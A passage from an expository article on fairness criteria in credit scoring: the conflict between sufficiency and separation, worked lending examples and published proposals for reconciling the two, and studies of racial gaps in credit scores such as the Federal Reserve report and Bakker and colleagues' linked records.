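| Refuse everyone | 0% | 0% | Nobody approved | 80%, 60% |
| Approve half the repayers and no defaulters | 50% | 0% | 100%, 100% | 67%, 43% |
| Approve all repayers and half the defaulters | 100% | 50% | 89%, 75% | 0%, 0% |

Only the first two rules also satisfy sufficiency. The second is a perfect prediction with its labels reversed, a case that Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022) include in their version of the theorem in *Beyond Impossibility*. Approving or refusing everyone trivially satisfies separation but fails sufficiency because the groups' base rates differ.

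The fifth rule is an exception to the conflict if predictive parity is defined as equal PPV alone. A lender that never approves a defaulter has a PPV of 100% in every group. If it also equalises TPR, it satisfies both separation and this looser form of predictive parity without predicting perfectly. It fails the strict form because a refused applicant in Group 1 is more likely to be a good borrower. Real lenders accept some defaults, so this exception has little practical use.

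A lender could also approve everyone in Group 1 and refuse everyone in Group 2. Group 1 then has no FOR and Group 2 has no PPV, so neither measure can be compared across the groups and the rule doesn't violate sufficiency. Benger and Ligett class such rules as degenerate. They are as far from separation as a rule can be, with a TPR of 100% in one group and zero in the other.

More interesting exceptions appear when the outcome has more than two values. Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, construct one that amounts to each person tossing three coins. Members of one group toss fair coins, and members of the other toss coins that land heads a quarter of the time. The outcome *Y* is the sequence of heads and tails, which has eight possible values, and the score *R* is the number of heads.

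Separation holds because the sequence determines the number of heads, so group adds no information about it. Sufficiency holds because, for a given number of heads, every possible order is equally likely in both groups. The groups' outcomes still differ considerably, with a 1/8 chance of three tails in one group and 27/64 in the other. Prediction is also imperfect, since a person with one head could have any of three sequences.

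The general proof does not apply to this example because a sequence with two heads never occurs with a score of one, which violates the positivity assumption. A lender that records only whether each borrower repaid or defaulted cannot avoid the conflict this way, because the argument from a single mixed score covers every case with only two outcomes.

### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Kleinberg and colleagues' equation allows a calibrated score to satisfy one balance condition. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) study how to keep a score calibrated by group while equalising the average score of either repayers or defaulters across groups. They also allow for equalising a weighted combination of the two kinds of error.

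Their method withholds information about some members of the group with the lower error. Suppose that calibrated scores average 0.90 among Group 1's repayers and 0.84 among Group 2's. The equation then gives an average of 0.40 for defaulters in Group 1 and 0.24 for those in Group 2. The lender picks 60% of Group 1 at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, 0.80. On average, 80% of these people repay, so the scores are still calibrated, and the average among Group 1's repayers falls to 0.84.

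But the average score among Group 1's defaulters rises to 0.64, and the gap between the two groups' defaulters grows from 0.16 to 0.40. Nobody in Group 2 receives a better score. In Group 1, a random draw now determines whether an excellent credit file affects an applicant's score.

The method would not work if Group 2's repayers averaged less than 0.80, because even withholding all information about Group 1 would not lower its repayers' average score enough. Pleiss and colleagues prove that when the method works, no other method can achieve lower error under the same conditions, provided the lender starts with the best calibrated scores it can obtain. They call the result "unsettling" and suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

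### Equal error rates from a calibrated score

The proofs apply sufficiency and separation to the same output. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict by requiring the score to be calibrated and the decision to have equal error rates.

The separation half of the lending table provides an example. Suppose each applicant's score is the repayment rate among people in the same group who received the same decision. In Group 1, approved applicants score 0.947 and refused applicants 0.333. In Group 2, the scores are 0.871 and 0.158. These scores are calibrated by group. A lender that breaks even at a repayment rate of 75% will approve applicants who score 0.947 or 0.871 and refuse the rest. This single cut-off gives both groups a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. Even a lender that knows each applicant's group has no financial reason to use it, because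 the score already gives the right probability.

Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a decision can come from a calibrated score in this way exactly when, in every group, PPV is at least as high as the cut-off and FOR is below it. With a cut-off of 90%, the example would fail because approved applicants in Group 2 repay only 87.1% of the time. With a cut-off of 75% and these base rates, the lender must approve repayers at least twice as often as defaulters, and refuse defaulters more than 4/3 times as often as repayers.

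The credit files must also be informative enough to produce the chosen TPR and FPR in both groups. Better data makes this easier. If repayment is harder to predict in one group, the designer may have to make worse decisions in the other to equalize these rates. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* also notes this drawback.

This solution suits someone who wants scores to mean the same thing in both groups and decisions to have equal error rates. However, neither the decision nor the score satisfies both sufficiency and separation. The decision's PPV and FOR still differ between groups, and the score isn't balanced, because repayers average 0.89 in Group 1 and 0.80 in Group 2. The designer must also use group membership to construct the score and, in general, discard some information that would make it more accurate. The two-value score in the example discards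 a great deal, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm searches for the most accurate score that meets the conditions.

### Approximate versions

No lender needs exact equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that accepting small differences does little to ease the conflict. Calibration and balance can hold approximately only if prediction is approximately perfect or the base rates are approximately equal.

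In the lending example, suppose that the scores are calibrated and that repayers have the same average score *y* in both groups. The gap between the defaulters' averages is then 4(1 − *y*) − 1.5(1 − *y*), or 2.5(1 − *y*). To keep this gap within 0.05, repayers must average at least 0.98, which is far higher than credit scores can achieve. If the base rates were 80% and 78%, an average of about 0.89 would be enough, so the conflict is much milder when the groups have similar repayment rates.

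Gultchin and colleagues object that Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem uses "approximately perfect" prediction in an odd sense, based on the average score of repayers. Suppose that a lender approves two applicants, one of whom repays, and refuses 100, of whom 99 would have repaid. A calibrated score based on these decisions gives each refused applicant 0.99, so repayers average more than 0.98. Prediction is then nearly perfect by that measure, even though the lender refuses 99 of the 100 applicants who would repay.

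Their own theorem uses the four rates directly. It assumes that no outcome or decision is very rare in either group. If sufficiency and separation both hold to within a small margin, then PPV, TPR and the corresponding rates for refusals must all be close to 100%, or all close to zero (as with reversed labels), unless the groups have nearly equal odds of repayment.

Gultchin and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging because it suggests that a fairly accurate model could keep both violations small. They train models to minimise whichever violation is larger, and report better trade-offs than existing methods on four datasets: COMPAS, census incomes, an American education survey and coloured images of handwritten digits. The models reduce the violations but don't eliminate them, and none of the datasets contains loans.

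Better prediction narrows the conflict. If the lender in the main example raised PPV from 90% to 95% and cut FOR from 40% to 20% in both groups, TPR would be 95% in Group 1 and 84% in Group 2. The TPR gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 11, and the FPR gap from 30 to 13.

Benger and Ligett (2025) measure how far a score departs from each criterion on average, then find the smallest departure from sufficiency possible for each departure from separation. If group membership adds no information about repayment beyond what the applicant's data already contains, these points form a curve that never rises as the departure from separation grows, and that flattens as it approaches exact sufficiency. Near that end, a lender may be able to move much closer to separation by accepting a small violation of sufficiency. Because the measures are averages, a small group can suffer a large violation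 without changing them much.

When the data leaves out group membership, as with credit files that omit race, exact sufficiency may be impossible. Benger and Ligett prove that it is impossible whenever the data carries less information about group membership than the repayment outcome does, even if the lender does not require separation.

Another option is to require equal PPV and equal FOR, and get as close to separation as possible. In their later work on calibrated scores, Benger and Ligett give an algorithm that finds the best such rule. The shared PPV must be above the higher base rate and the shared FOR below the lower one, so in the lending example PPV must exceed 80% and FOR must be under 60%. Each additional group narrows the choice further, and sometimes only degenerate rules remain.

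Benger and Ligett tested the approach on FICO score statistics for white and black Americans. The most accurate rule with equal PPV and FOR was correct for 86.8% of people, compared with 88.2% for the most accurate rule without that requirement. The equalised rule treats the groups differently, makes some decisions about white applicants at random, and still violates separation. The algorithm can choose the rule with the smallest violation, which in their experiments was often nearly as accurate as the best one.

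### Changing the base rates

All of these approaches take the groups' repayment rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead models people who respond to the stakes of a decision, complying with a rule if the benefit to them outweighs the burden of complying. If a decision maker could adjust the stakes until both groups complied equally often, base rates would be equal and a single decision rule could give both groups equal error rates and equal PPV.

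However, compliance may be systematically harder for one group, and the paper proves that equal PPV then requires higher stakes for that group. For a lender, this might mean setting larger rewards for repayment, or larger penalties for default, for borrowers from the group that finds repayment harder. The error rates and PPV would match, but the lender would offer the two groups different terms.

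## Unequal precision at the approval cut-off

A lender that applies a single approval cut-off to a score will usually break predictive parity, even if the score is calibrated in every group. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and sorts them into three bands by score. Within each band, applicants from both groups repay at the same rate.

| Repayment rate in the band | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
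|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 200 |
| 80% | 300 | 400 |
| 50% | 100 | 400 |

If the lender gains $200 on a repaid loan and loses $600 on a default, it breaks even at a repayment rate of 75%, so it approves the top two bands in both groups. In Group A it approves 900 people, of whom 810 repay, so the PPV is 90%. In Group B it approves 600, of whom 510 repay, so the PPV is 85%.

The gap arises because the PPV of a calibrated score is the average score of the people approved. Two-thirds of the approved applicants in Group A are in the top band, compared with one-third in Group B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that equal repayment rates at each score do not imply equal precision above a cut-off, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently. If someone knows that an applicant was approved but doesn't know the score, the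 applicant's group therefore still gives information about how likely they are to repay.

The error rates differ by more than the PPVs. TPR is 94% in Group A (810 of 860 repayers) and 72% in Group B (510 of 710), and FPR is 64% in Group A and 31% in Group B. FOR is 50% in both groups, but only because everyone the lender refuses is in the same band. For the same reason, a lender that approved only the top band would have a PPV of 95% in both groups.

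Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) prove in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that, for some calibrated scores, a single cut-off equalises PPV only if it approves just the highest score. In their example, one group is spread evenly over ten scores, while in the other group higher scores are more common. Any lower cut-off then gives the second group a higher PPV. Real credit scores have hundreds of values, so approving only the highest is of little use to a lender.

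### Inframarginality

The marginal borrowers in the example, those who only just qualify, repay 80% of the time in both groups. But PPV also counts approved applicants well above the cut-off, and Group A has more of them. Average repayment among everyone approved can therefore differ between groups even when the lender applies the same standard at the cut-off, which is known as the problem of inframarginality. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives an example in which a cut-off of 50% produces repayment rates of 71% in one group and 64% in the other.

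Comparing PPVs can even make a lender seem to favour the group it discriminates against. Suppose the lender discriminates against Group B by refusing a random half of its applicants in the 80% band. Group B's PPV rises to 87.5%, still below Group A's 90%, so the lender appears more lenient towards Group B when it is actually stricter. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, warn that outcome tests, which check for bias by comparing how loans to different groups turned out, can be misleading in this way.

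Corbett-Davies and Goel regard such gaps as an expected consequence of accurate risk estimates when groups have different distributions of risk. They argue that removing them often means treating low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or the reverse.

### The price of equal PPV

To raise Group B's PPV to 90%, the lender can keep approving all 200 applicants in the top band but only 100 of the 400 in the middle band. Of these 300 people, 270 repay. Approvals in Group B fall from 600 to 300, and its TPR drops from 72% to 38%. This step towards predictive parity moves the lender much further from separation, widening the TPR gap between the groups from 22 percentage points to 56 and the FPR gap from 33 points to 54.

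The 300 people who lose their loans each have an 80% chance of repaying, and the lender still approves everyone in Group A with the same chance. The lender also loses the $12,000 it earned on those loans, an average of $40 each.

The lender could instead lower Group A's PPV to 85%, but only by turning away some of the group's best applicants, because approving everyone in Group A gives a PPV of 86%, the group's base rate. The least costly way is to approve everyone in the two lower bands and only 500 of the 600 people in the top band.

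Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) prove in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* that the most profitable way to equalise PPV is sometimes to refuse the applicants most likely to repay. Once the lender has set a target PPV, the average profit per loan is fixed, so if that profit is positive the lender wants to make as many loans as possible. When the target is above a group's base rate, the lender approves everyone above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. When the target is below the base rate, the lender sets a ceiling on the predicted probability of repayment and refuses everyone above it.

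In the three-band example, lowering Group A's PPV to 85% would cost $36,000, so the lender would instead cut approvals in Group B, which would cost $12,000. But if Group A had only 100 applicants, in the same proportions, lowering its PPV would cost $3,600. The lender would then approve Group A's weakest applicants and refuse some of its strongest.

Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Their hypothetical bank gains 7 units on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so without a fairness rule it approves anyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying. The groups have base rates of 39% and 60%.

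- With groups of equal size, the best rule with equal PPV has a cut-off of 44% for the disadvantaged group and 8% for the advantaged group.
- When the advantaged group is a tenth of the size of the other, the cut-off for the disadvantaged group is 37%. In the advantaged group, the bank approves everyone with a repayment chance of up to 84% and refuses everyone above that.

Few real lenders lose less on a default than they gain on a repaid loan, so these cut-offs are unrealistic. The three-band example shows that a ceiling can also be optimal when defaults are more expensive.

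Canetti and colleagues call holding the disadvantaged group to a higher standard "blatantly unfair", and suspect that equal PPV will require it in many settings. Equal PPV does not always require this. In another of Baumann and colleagues' simulations, the base rates were 58% and 60%, and a single cut-off gave the disadvantaged group a slightly higher PPV. Equalising PPV then lowered that group's cut-off to 27% and raised the other's to 33%. Whether equalising PPV helps or harms a group therefore depends on the whole distribution of scores. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) questions whether such constraints are appropriate, because in some cases they leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

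### Equalising PPV and FOR together

When the lender raises Group B's PPV to 90%, the group's FOR rises to 63%, while Group A's stays at 50%, so the strict form of predictive parity fails. Canetti and colleagues prove that separate cut-offs cannot always equalise both PPV and FOR, even when base rates are equal. In their example, both groups have a base rate of 50%, but one group's scores are spread evenly between 10% and 90%, while the other's are more concentrated around 50%. The score is less informative about the second group, and no pair of cut-offs gives the two groups the same PPV and the same FOR.

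Benger and Ligett, in the work on calibrated scores mentioned earlier, give an exact solution that uses lotteries as well as cut-offs. They first work out which pairs of PPV and FOR a lender can achieve in a single group, given its calibrated scores:

1. Fix the share of the group that the lender approves. Since the base rate is the average of PPV and FOR, weighted by the approval rate, the possible pairs lie on a straight line. A higher PPV means a lower FOR.
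2. The best pair on the line comes from approving people from the highest score downwards, with a lottery in the last band if there are not enough loans for everyone in it.
3. Mixing this rule with a lottery that ignores scores gives the worse pairs on the line, down to the point where PPV and FOR both equal the base rate.
4. Repeating this for every approval rate produces the feasible region, the set of all achievable pairs.

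The lender's best options lie on the outer edge of the region. Along it, a higher PPV comes with an equal or higher FOR, because a stricter lender refuses better applicants. In the three-band example, approving only the top band in Group A gives a PPV of 95% and an FOR of 72.5%, while approving the top two bands gives 90% and 50%. In Group B, approving only the top band gives 95% and 65%, while approving the top two gives 85% and 50%.

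A rule satisfies sufficiency if its pair lies in both groups' regions, but none of these four pairs does. For example, Group B cannot match Group A's PPV of 90% and FOR of 50%, because Group B's FOR is at least 63% when its PPV is 90%. Every sufficient rule in this example must therefore decide some cases by lottery, unless it treats everyone in at least one group alike.

The most profitable of these rules has a PPV of 91% and an FOR of 63.5%. It approves everyone in the top band and nobody in the bottom band. In the middle band, it approves 73% of applicants in Group A and 18% in Group B.

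| Groups A and B | Single cut-off | Equal PPV | Equal PPV and FOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 900, 600 | 900, 300 | 818, 273 |
| PPV | 90%, 85% | 90%, 90% | 91%, 91% |
| FOR | 50%, 50% | 50%, 63% | 63.5%, 63.5% |
| TPR | 94%, 72% | 94%, 38% | 87%, 35% |
| FPR | 64%, 31% | 64%, 10% | 53%, 8% |
| Total profit | $156,000 | $144,000 | $139,600 |

The lender needs the lottery in this rule only because the score bands are so wide. With a more finely graded score, it could use a separate cut-off for each group and get almost the same result. This works because the edges of the two groups' regions happen to cross at this pair. Elsewhere, a pair on the edge of one region lies inside the other, so the lender has to make worse decisions in one group than that group's scores allow.

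Suppose the lender wants a PPV of 90% and an FOR of 63% in both groups. This pair lies on Group B's edge, but Group A could do better. One way to bring Group A down to the same pair is to pick about 12% of its applicants at random and approve 85% of those by lottery, whatever their scores. Some applicants in the top band are then refused loans while some in the bottom band get them. Baumann and colleagues prove that, except where the edges cross, sufficiency causes this kind of unfairness within every group but one.

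For a given number of loans, a higher shared PPV means fewer defaults, so the best sufficient rule lies on the edge of the region that the groups share. Benger and Ligett's algorithm therefore has to search only this edge. The sufficient rule closest to separation also lies there.

### The 2003 credit score data

Benger and Ligett tested their method on a dataset often used in fair-lending research, from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Federal Reserve staff obtained the credit records of a nationally representative random sample of 301,536 anonymous people from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus. The sample was drawn on 30 June 2003, and TransUnion updated the records at the end of 2004. Staff matched the records to demographic information held by the Social Security Administration and also used data from a commercial demographic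 company and the 2000 census.

The scores are TransUnion's TransRisk scores, which run from 300 to 850, though researchers usually call them FICO scores. Hardt and colleagues divide people into Asian, black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white groups, and count someone as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, 18% of people defaulted in this sense, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%. The default rates in the dataset are therefore much higher than the risk of default on a typical new loan.

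The public version gives each group's size, score distribution and default rate at each score, but no individual records. Researchers can apply any cut-off and calculate all four rates, because the default rates include people whom a lender using that cut-off would have refused. But the sample is more than 20 years old and consists of people with credit records, who were not necessarily applying for loans.

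### Sufficient decisions on the credit data

Benger and Ligett used the white and black groups. They replaced each score with the repayment rate of people in the same group who had that score, so the scores were calibrated by construction. An American lender that used race this way would face legal problems. They compared the unconstrained rule that maximises accuracy, which approves anyone more likely to repay than default, with the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency.

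They did not publish approval rates, TPRs or FPRs, but their other figures imply the approximate values in the table.

| | Unconstrained, white | Unconstrained, black | Sufficient, white | Sufficient, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 91% | 79% | 91% | 91% |
| FOR | 20% | 13% | 23% | 23% |
| Approved (approximate) | 79% | 32% | 77% | 15% |
| TPR (approximate) | 94% | 74% | 93% | 41% |
| FPR (approximate) | 29% | 10% | 28% | 2% |

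The drop in overall accuracy, from 0.8819 to 0.8676, seems small, but the rule harms black people most, and they make up only about 12% of the two groups combined. The rule approves roughly half as many of them, and the TPR gap grows from about 20 percentage points to about 52. Accuracy falls from about 84% to 79% for black people, but by less than one point for white people.

The sufficient rule closest to separation has a PPV of 93%, an FOR of 26% and an accuracy of 0.8659, but it is barely closer to separation than the most accurate sufficient rule. Benger and Ligett measure the departure from separation by comparing each group's approval rate with the overall rate among people with the same repayment outcome, then averaging the differences. The result is 0.0702 for this rule, about 0.0706 for the most accurate sufficient rule and about 0.04 for the unconstrained rule. This rule also lowers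 the TPR for black people further, to about 31%, but the average still improves slightly because the gap in FPR narrows.

These figures are for a lender that loses as much by rejecting a good customer as by lending to a defaulter. A lender that loses more on defaults would approve fewer people in both groups, and the gaps would change in size. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how sufficiency can work than of what it would cost a particular lender.

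The method also depends on calibration. If the scores are wrong by at most some amount, the PPVs of the two groups can differ by up to twice that amount, and so can their FORs. Benger and Ligett tested this on California census data, predicting whether men and women earned more than $50,000. They had to estimate the calibrated scores. Their rule cut the average PPV gap from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5 and the average FOR gap from 3.3 points to 0.4, while accuracy fell only from 0.8190 to 0.8167. Sufficiency thus reduced performance much less here than in the credit data, where the unconstrained PPV gap was over 12 points.

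### Leaving some applicants undecided

Canetti and colleagues propose another way to equalise PPV and FOR: letting the scoring system abstain. The lender sets two cut-offs for each group, approves applicants above the upper one, refuses those below the lower one, and passes the rest to another process, such as a manual review. In the three-band example, the lender could approve the top band, refuse the bottom band and review the middle band. Among the applicants it decides automatically, PPV is 95% and FOR is 50% in both groups, but TPR is 92% in Group A and 49% in Group B.

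The lender can equalise all four rates among the automatic decisions by referring applicants for review at random, with probabilities that depend on score and group, until the remaining applicants have the same distribution of scores in both groups. In the example, it can leave 200 people from the top band, 300 from the middle and 100 from the bottom in each group for automatic decisions. Approving the top two bands then gives both groups a PPV of 86%, an FOR of 50%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 58%.

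To achieve this, the lender must review 40% of each group. In Group A, it refers 400 people, all from the top band, so two-thirds of the group's best applicants must wait for a decision the lender could easily have made from the score. In Group B, it refers 100 people from the middle band and 300 from the bottom. The automatic decisions satisfy both sufficiency and separation only because the remaining applicants have equal base rates.

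The reviewers still have to decide about everyone else. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that equal rates among the automatic decisions do not guarantee that the whole process is fair. If the reviewers never made mistakes, one might call the process fair on other grounds, but the impossibility proofs still apply to the automatic and manual decisions combined.

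## Population records of credit scores in use

Testing whether the credit scores that lenders use meet either criterion requires records of each person's score, later repayment and group. American lenders mostly lack data on race, because federal law generally bars them from asking about it except on mortgage applications. Researchers have therefore had to link credit files to outside data on race, and their results depend on how good the link is.

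### The Federal Reserve's 2003 sample

Congress ordered the first large study of this kind, the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). The 2003 data in the previous section come from this report. The Board's staff ranked people from 0 to 100 by credit score. The average rank was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for black people. More than half of black people were in the bottom fifth.

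To test whether a score meant the same thing in each group, the staff compared each group's rate of serious delinquency with the rate for the whole population at the same scores. Over 18 months, 65.9% of black borrowers had at least one seriously delinquent account, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their scores. For newly opened accounts, the figures were 21.7% and 18.3%. The scores therefore understated black borrowers' risk on average, which violates sufficiency. The comparison somewhat understates the difference between black and white borrowers, because the population benchmark includes black borrowers.

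Asian, married and foreign-born people, by contrast, repaid better than their scores predicted. On new loans (excluding student loans and utility and medical accounts), recent immigrants defaulted over 25% less often than predicted. Their credit files are short, like those of young people, who tend to repay less reliably.

The result for people under 30 depended on the definition of default. The public dataset used the TransRisk score, and young people did worse than it predicted. They did better than an early version of VantageScore predicted on some measures. Its developers had trained it on a measure close to the share of a person's accounts that go bad, and on that measure young people did about as predicted. A score can thus be sufficient for one definition of repayment and not for another.

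The Federal Reserve Board found that black people's delinquency rate was 5.6 percentage points higher than predicted, and that controlling for age, marital status and neighbourhood characteristics reduced the difference only to 4.7 points. Differences in lender, loan type and interest rate explained virtually none of the racial gap on new loans. This is evidence against the idea that black borrowers defaulted more because they got worse terms, although the Board's staff had to estimate interest rates from the credit records and had no rates for credit cards.

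Federal Reserve Board staff then built their own scoring model and refitted it on people of a single race, so that no item in the credit file could be weighted for acting as a proxy for race. The scores hardly changed, so the Board concluded that the items in its model were not proxies for race. It also concluded that the length of a credit history was partly a proxy for age.

### VantageScore's test

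VantageScore tests its own model for the same property. VantageScore (2023) calls it a "critical requirement" that people from different groups with similar scores should not have significantly different default rates. This is close to a definition of sufficiency. The company announced in VantageScore (2018) that VantageScore 4.0 showed no statistical bias against minority groups, and said in its 2022 assessment that its scores were equally predictive regardless of ethnicity.

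VantageScore (2022) describes the method, a chi-square test. For each band of scores, the analyst compares a group's default rate with the rate for other people in the band. A difference too large to attribute to chance counts as evidence of bias. The company did not know anyone's race, so it matched each file to census data by ZIP code and used the make-up of the neighbourhood as a stand-in. It had tested the previous model the same way, on a million holders of credit cards or mortgages (VantageScore, 2015).

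The two studies, about a decade apart, reached opposite conclusions about different scores. Either credit scores had improved or one of the methods was misleading.

### Linked records for 25 million people

Bakker and colleagues had much better data. They used encrypted Social Security numbers to link one national bureau's credit files to census responses and federal tax returns for more than 25 million people. Race is self-reported in the census, and parents' income comes from the tax returns on which they claimed the person as a dependant. One sample includes everyone the researchers could match who had a Social Security number and was born between 1978 and 1985. The other is a random 1% of people of all ages. The credit files are snapshots taken every four years from June 2004 to June 2020, and each includes a VantageScore 4.0.

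Groups differed more in their credit scores than in whether they had a credit file. By age 30, 91% of all people and 94% of black people had a file. In 2020 the average score was 746 for Asian people, 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for black people. The median scores of white and black people were further apart than the averages, at 743 and 604, and 604 is only just above the subprime band.

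To test credit scores for bias, Bakker and colleagues took people's scores in 2016 and checked who fell at least 90 days behind on any account by 2020. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of black people fell that far behind, compared with 52% of Hispanic people, 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people.

They then reversed the comparison, grouping people by what happened to their debts and comparing their earlier scores. The table combines the two tests for the 1978–85 cohorts. The average scores come from the *Online Appendix* to the 2026 version of the paper. The base rate in the last row follows from those averages and each group's overall average.

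| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, among people scoring 650 | 53% | 39% | 48% | 61% |
| Average score of people who repaid | 735 | 660 | 699 | 752 |
| Average score of people who fell delinquent | 591 | 552 | 582 | 617 |
| Base rate (approximate) | 62% | 24% | 45% | 77% |

The first row shows the score is not sufficient. A lender who knows that two applicants both score 650 can still improve the forecast by learning their race, and the correction would make the forecast less favorable for the black applicant.

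The next two rows show that the score is not balanced either, so it cannot satisfy separation. Among people who repaid, black people had scored 75 points lower on average than white people (71 points in the 2025 version by Bakker and colleagues). The average black repayer scored 660, one point short of the prime band, while the average white repayer was well inside it. Among people who became delinquent, black people had scored 39 points lower than white people.

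The score therefore fails both criteria. Judged by sufficiency, it favours black borrowers over white borrowers with the same score, but judged by separation, it disadvantages black borrowers who go on to repay.

Differences by parental income follow the same pattern as differences by race. At a score of 650, 54% of people whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income fell delinquent, compared with 43% of those whose parents were in the top fifth. The gap by county was similar, with 55% of people from the counties with the worst repayment falling delinquent at that score, compared with 43% from the counties with the best. Yet among people who repaid, those from lower-income families had scored 41 points lower than those from higher-income families.

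### Why fixing one failure worsens the other

The impossibility proofs show that a score cannot satisfy both sufficiency and separation when base rates differ this much. A score can also violate both, as this one does to some degree.

Bakker and colleagues estimate that if the score included the predictive information in race, and people went on repaying as they do now, the gap between average black and white scores would grow from 100 points to about 130. A score of 650 would then indicate roughly the same chance of repayment for both groups. But the adjustment would also apply to people who will repay, because nobody can identify them in advance. If the adjustment were the same size at every score, the gap between black and white repayers would grow from 75 points to about 105.

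Balance would require a smaller gap between the groups' average scores than the actual one of about 100 points. If black repayers averaged 735 and black delinquents 591, as their white counterparts did, the gap would be about 55 points. Some gap would remain because a larger share of black people fall delinquent, and delinquents score lower. Sufficiency would require a gap larger than the actual one. Under Darlington's 1971 formulas, sufficiency likewise requires a larger group difference than balance does.

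Raising black borrowers' scores to achieve balance would make the first row of the table worse. A black borrower who now scores 580 might score 650, so black borrowers at 650 would have an even higher risk of delinquency than they do today.

### People who never pay late

The gap is much smaller among people with no payment 30 or more days late between 1997 and 2020. The *Online Appendix* gives their average 2016 score as 551 for white people and 535 for black people. Both averages are oddly low, below the 591 for white people who fell 90 days behind, perhaps because many people with spotless records have barely used credit. The 16-point difference therefore deserves less weight than the 75-point one.

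The 2025 version of the study used scores from 2012 and found a similar gap of 13 points, which was wider among young people. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, reports that black 25-year-olds with spotless records scored more than 30 points below their white counterparts, and that the gap more than halved by middle age.

People who never pay late can still have different scores because the score also depends on how much of their credit they use, how long they have had it and what kinds they have. In 2020, black people in the 1978–85 cohorts were using 46% of their credit card limits on average, compared with 29% for white people. The two groups owed similar amounts on their cards, but black people had much lower limits. Black people were also about half as likely to be an authorized user on someone else's card, such as a parent's, which can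 give a young person a longer and better credit history. These differences do not prove what causes the score gap that remains among people who never pay late.

### The dispute over ZIP codes

VantageScore's test and the linked records cover the same score in overlapping years, so an improvement in the score cannot explain why their results differ. Bakker and colleagues repeated their own test using the racial make-up of people's ZIP codes instead of their census answers about race, and reproduced VantageScore's finding of no bias. To match the company's method, they also excluded people who already had a 90-day delinquency in 2016, but this made little difference. They conclude that VantageScore found no bias mainly because it used ZIP codes as a proxy for individual race.

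For example, suppose two ZIP codes have equal numbers of people scoring 650, one ZIP code is 70% black and the other is 10% black, and in both places 61% of black people and 47% of everyone else fall delinquent. The overall delinquency rates are 56.8% in the first ZIP code and 48.4% in the second. If an analyst counts each resident as black in proportion to the ZIP code's black share, the estimated rates are about 56% for black people and just over 50% for others. The estimated gap is about five percentage points instead of the real 14, because the analyst has counted many people in the wrong group.

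Dilution like this would not by itself remove a gap, but it makes the gap much more likely to fall within the limits the company treats as normal. The Federal Reserve Board had seen a similar effect in 2007. When its staff used the racial make-up of a person's census block (an area much smaller than a ZIP code) instead of the person's own race, the difference in average rank between black and white people fell from 28.4 points to 15.1.

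Proxies can also be accurate on one measure and fail on another. In the linked data, the median score in ZIP codes that were more than 60% black was 602, close to the true median of 604 for black people. An analyst who checked the proxy against median scores would have thought it accurate but still missed the difference in delinquency at a given score.

The evidence from individual records is therefore much stronger, and it agrees across two scores and two periods. The gaps also seem to extend beyond VantageScore. The *Online Appendix* reports similar gaps when the researchers forecast delinquency themselves from the credit file, and when they changed the definition of late payment or the follow-up period. They attribute the problem to the information in the file rather than to one company's formula. But the forecast they show is a simple logit that uses the VantageScore plus balances on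 four kinds of debt, so a more flexible model might still do better.

Economists who compared a widely used credit score with a machine-learning model of default found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, mainly because it handled poor-quality data better, and those groups' credit standing improved as a result. This doesn't contradict the estimate that adding race would widen the gap. Making better use of a limited credit history can identify good borrowers whom the old score grouped with bad ones, whereas adding race lowers the scores of good and bad black borrowers alike.

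### Why the gap is widest among the young

The difference in delinquency between black and white people with the same credit score is largest in early adulthood. Bakker and colleagues estimate it at 23% at age 25. This appears to mean percentage points, since the figure is a coefficient from a linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome. The difference shrinks by age 30 and then stays roughly stable.

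This is probably because a score can reflect missed payments only after they happen. The groups' delinquency rates diverge in people's early twenties, when most files contain little history, so the file of a 22-year-old who is about to fall behind looks much like the file of one who isn't. Once the missed payments are on file, the score falls, and more of the group difference in delinquency shows up as a difference in scores.

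The Federal Reserve Board described in general terms how scores should drift down as missed payments accumulate in a group that repays worse than its scores predict, and rise in a group that repays better. A failure of sufficiency at one age can therefore become a gap in scores at a later age. However, the average black-white gap is 95 points at age 25 and 92 points at age 60, so most of it is in place by age 25.

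Individuals' scores also change slowly. Bakker and colleagues sorted people in their twenties into fifths by their 2008 scores. The second and fourth fifths were 134 points apart then and still 122 points apart in 2020.

Most of the early missed payments are on bills rather than loans. Among black 30-year-olds, 36% had a recent non-medical bill in collections, typically for a phone, television or utility service, and 24% had a medical one. Credit cards accounted for 15%, student loans for 14%, car loans for 10% and mortgages for almost none. Those with utility bills in collections owed an average of $984 on them. VantageScore has since stopped counting medical collections, so results for its current scores may differ somewhat from those in the study.

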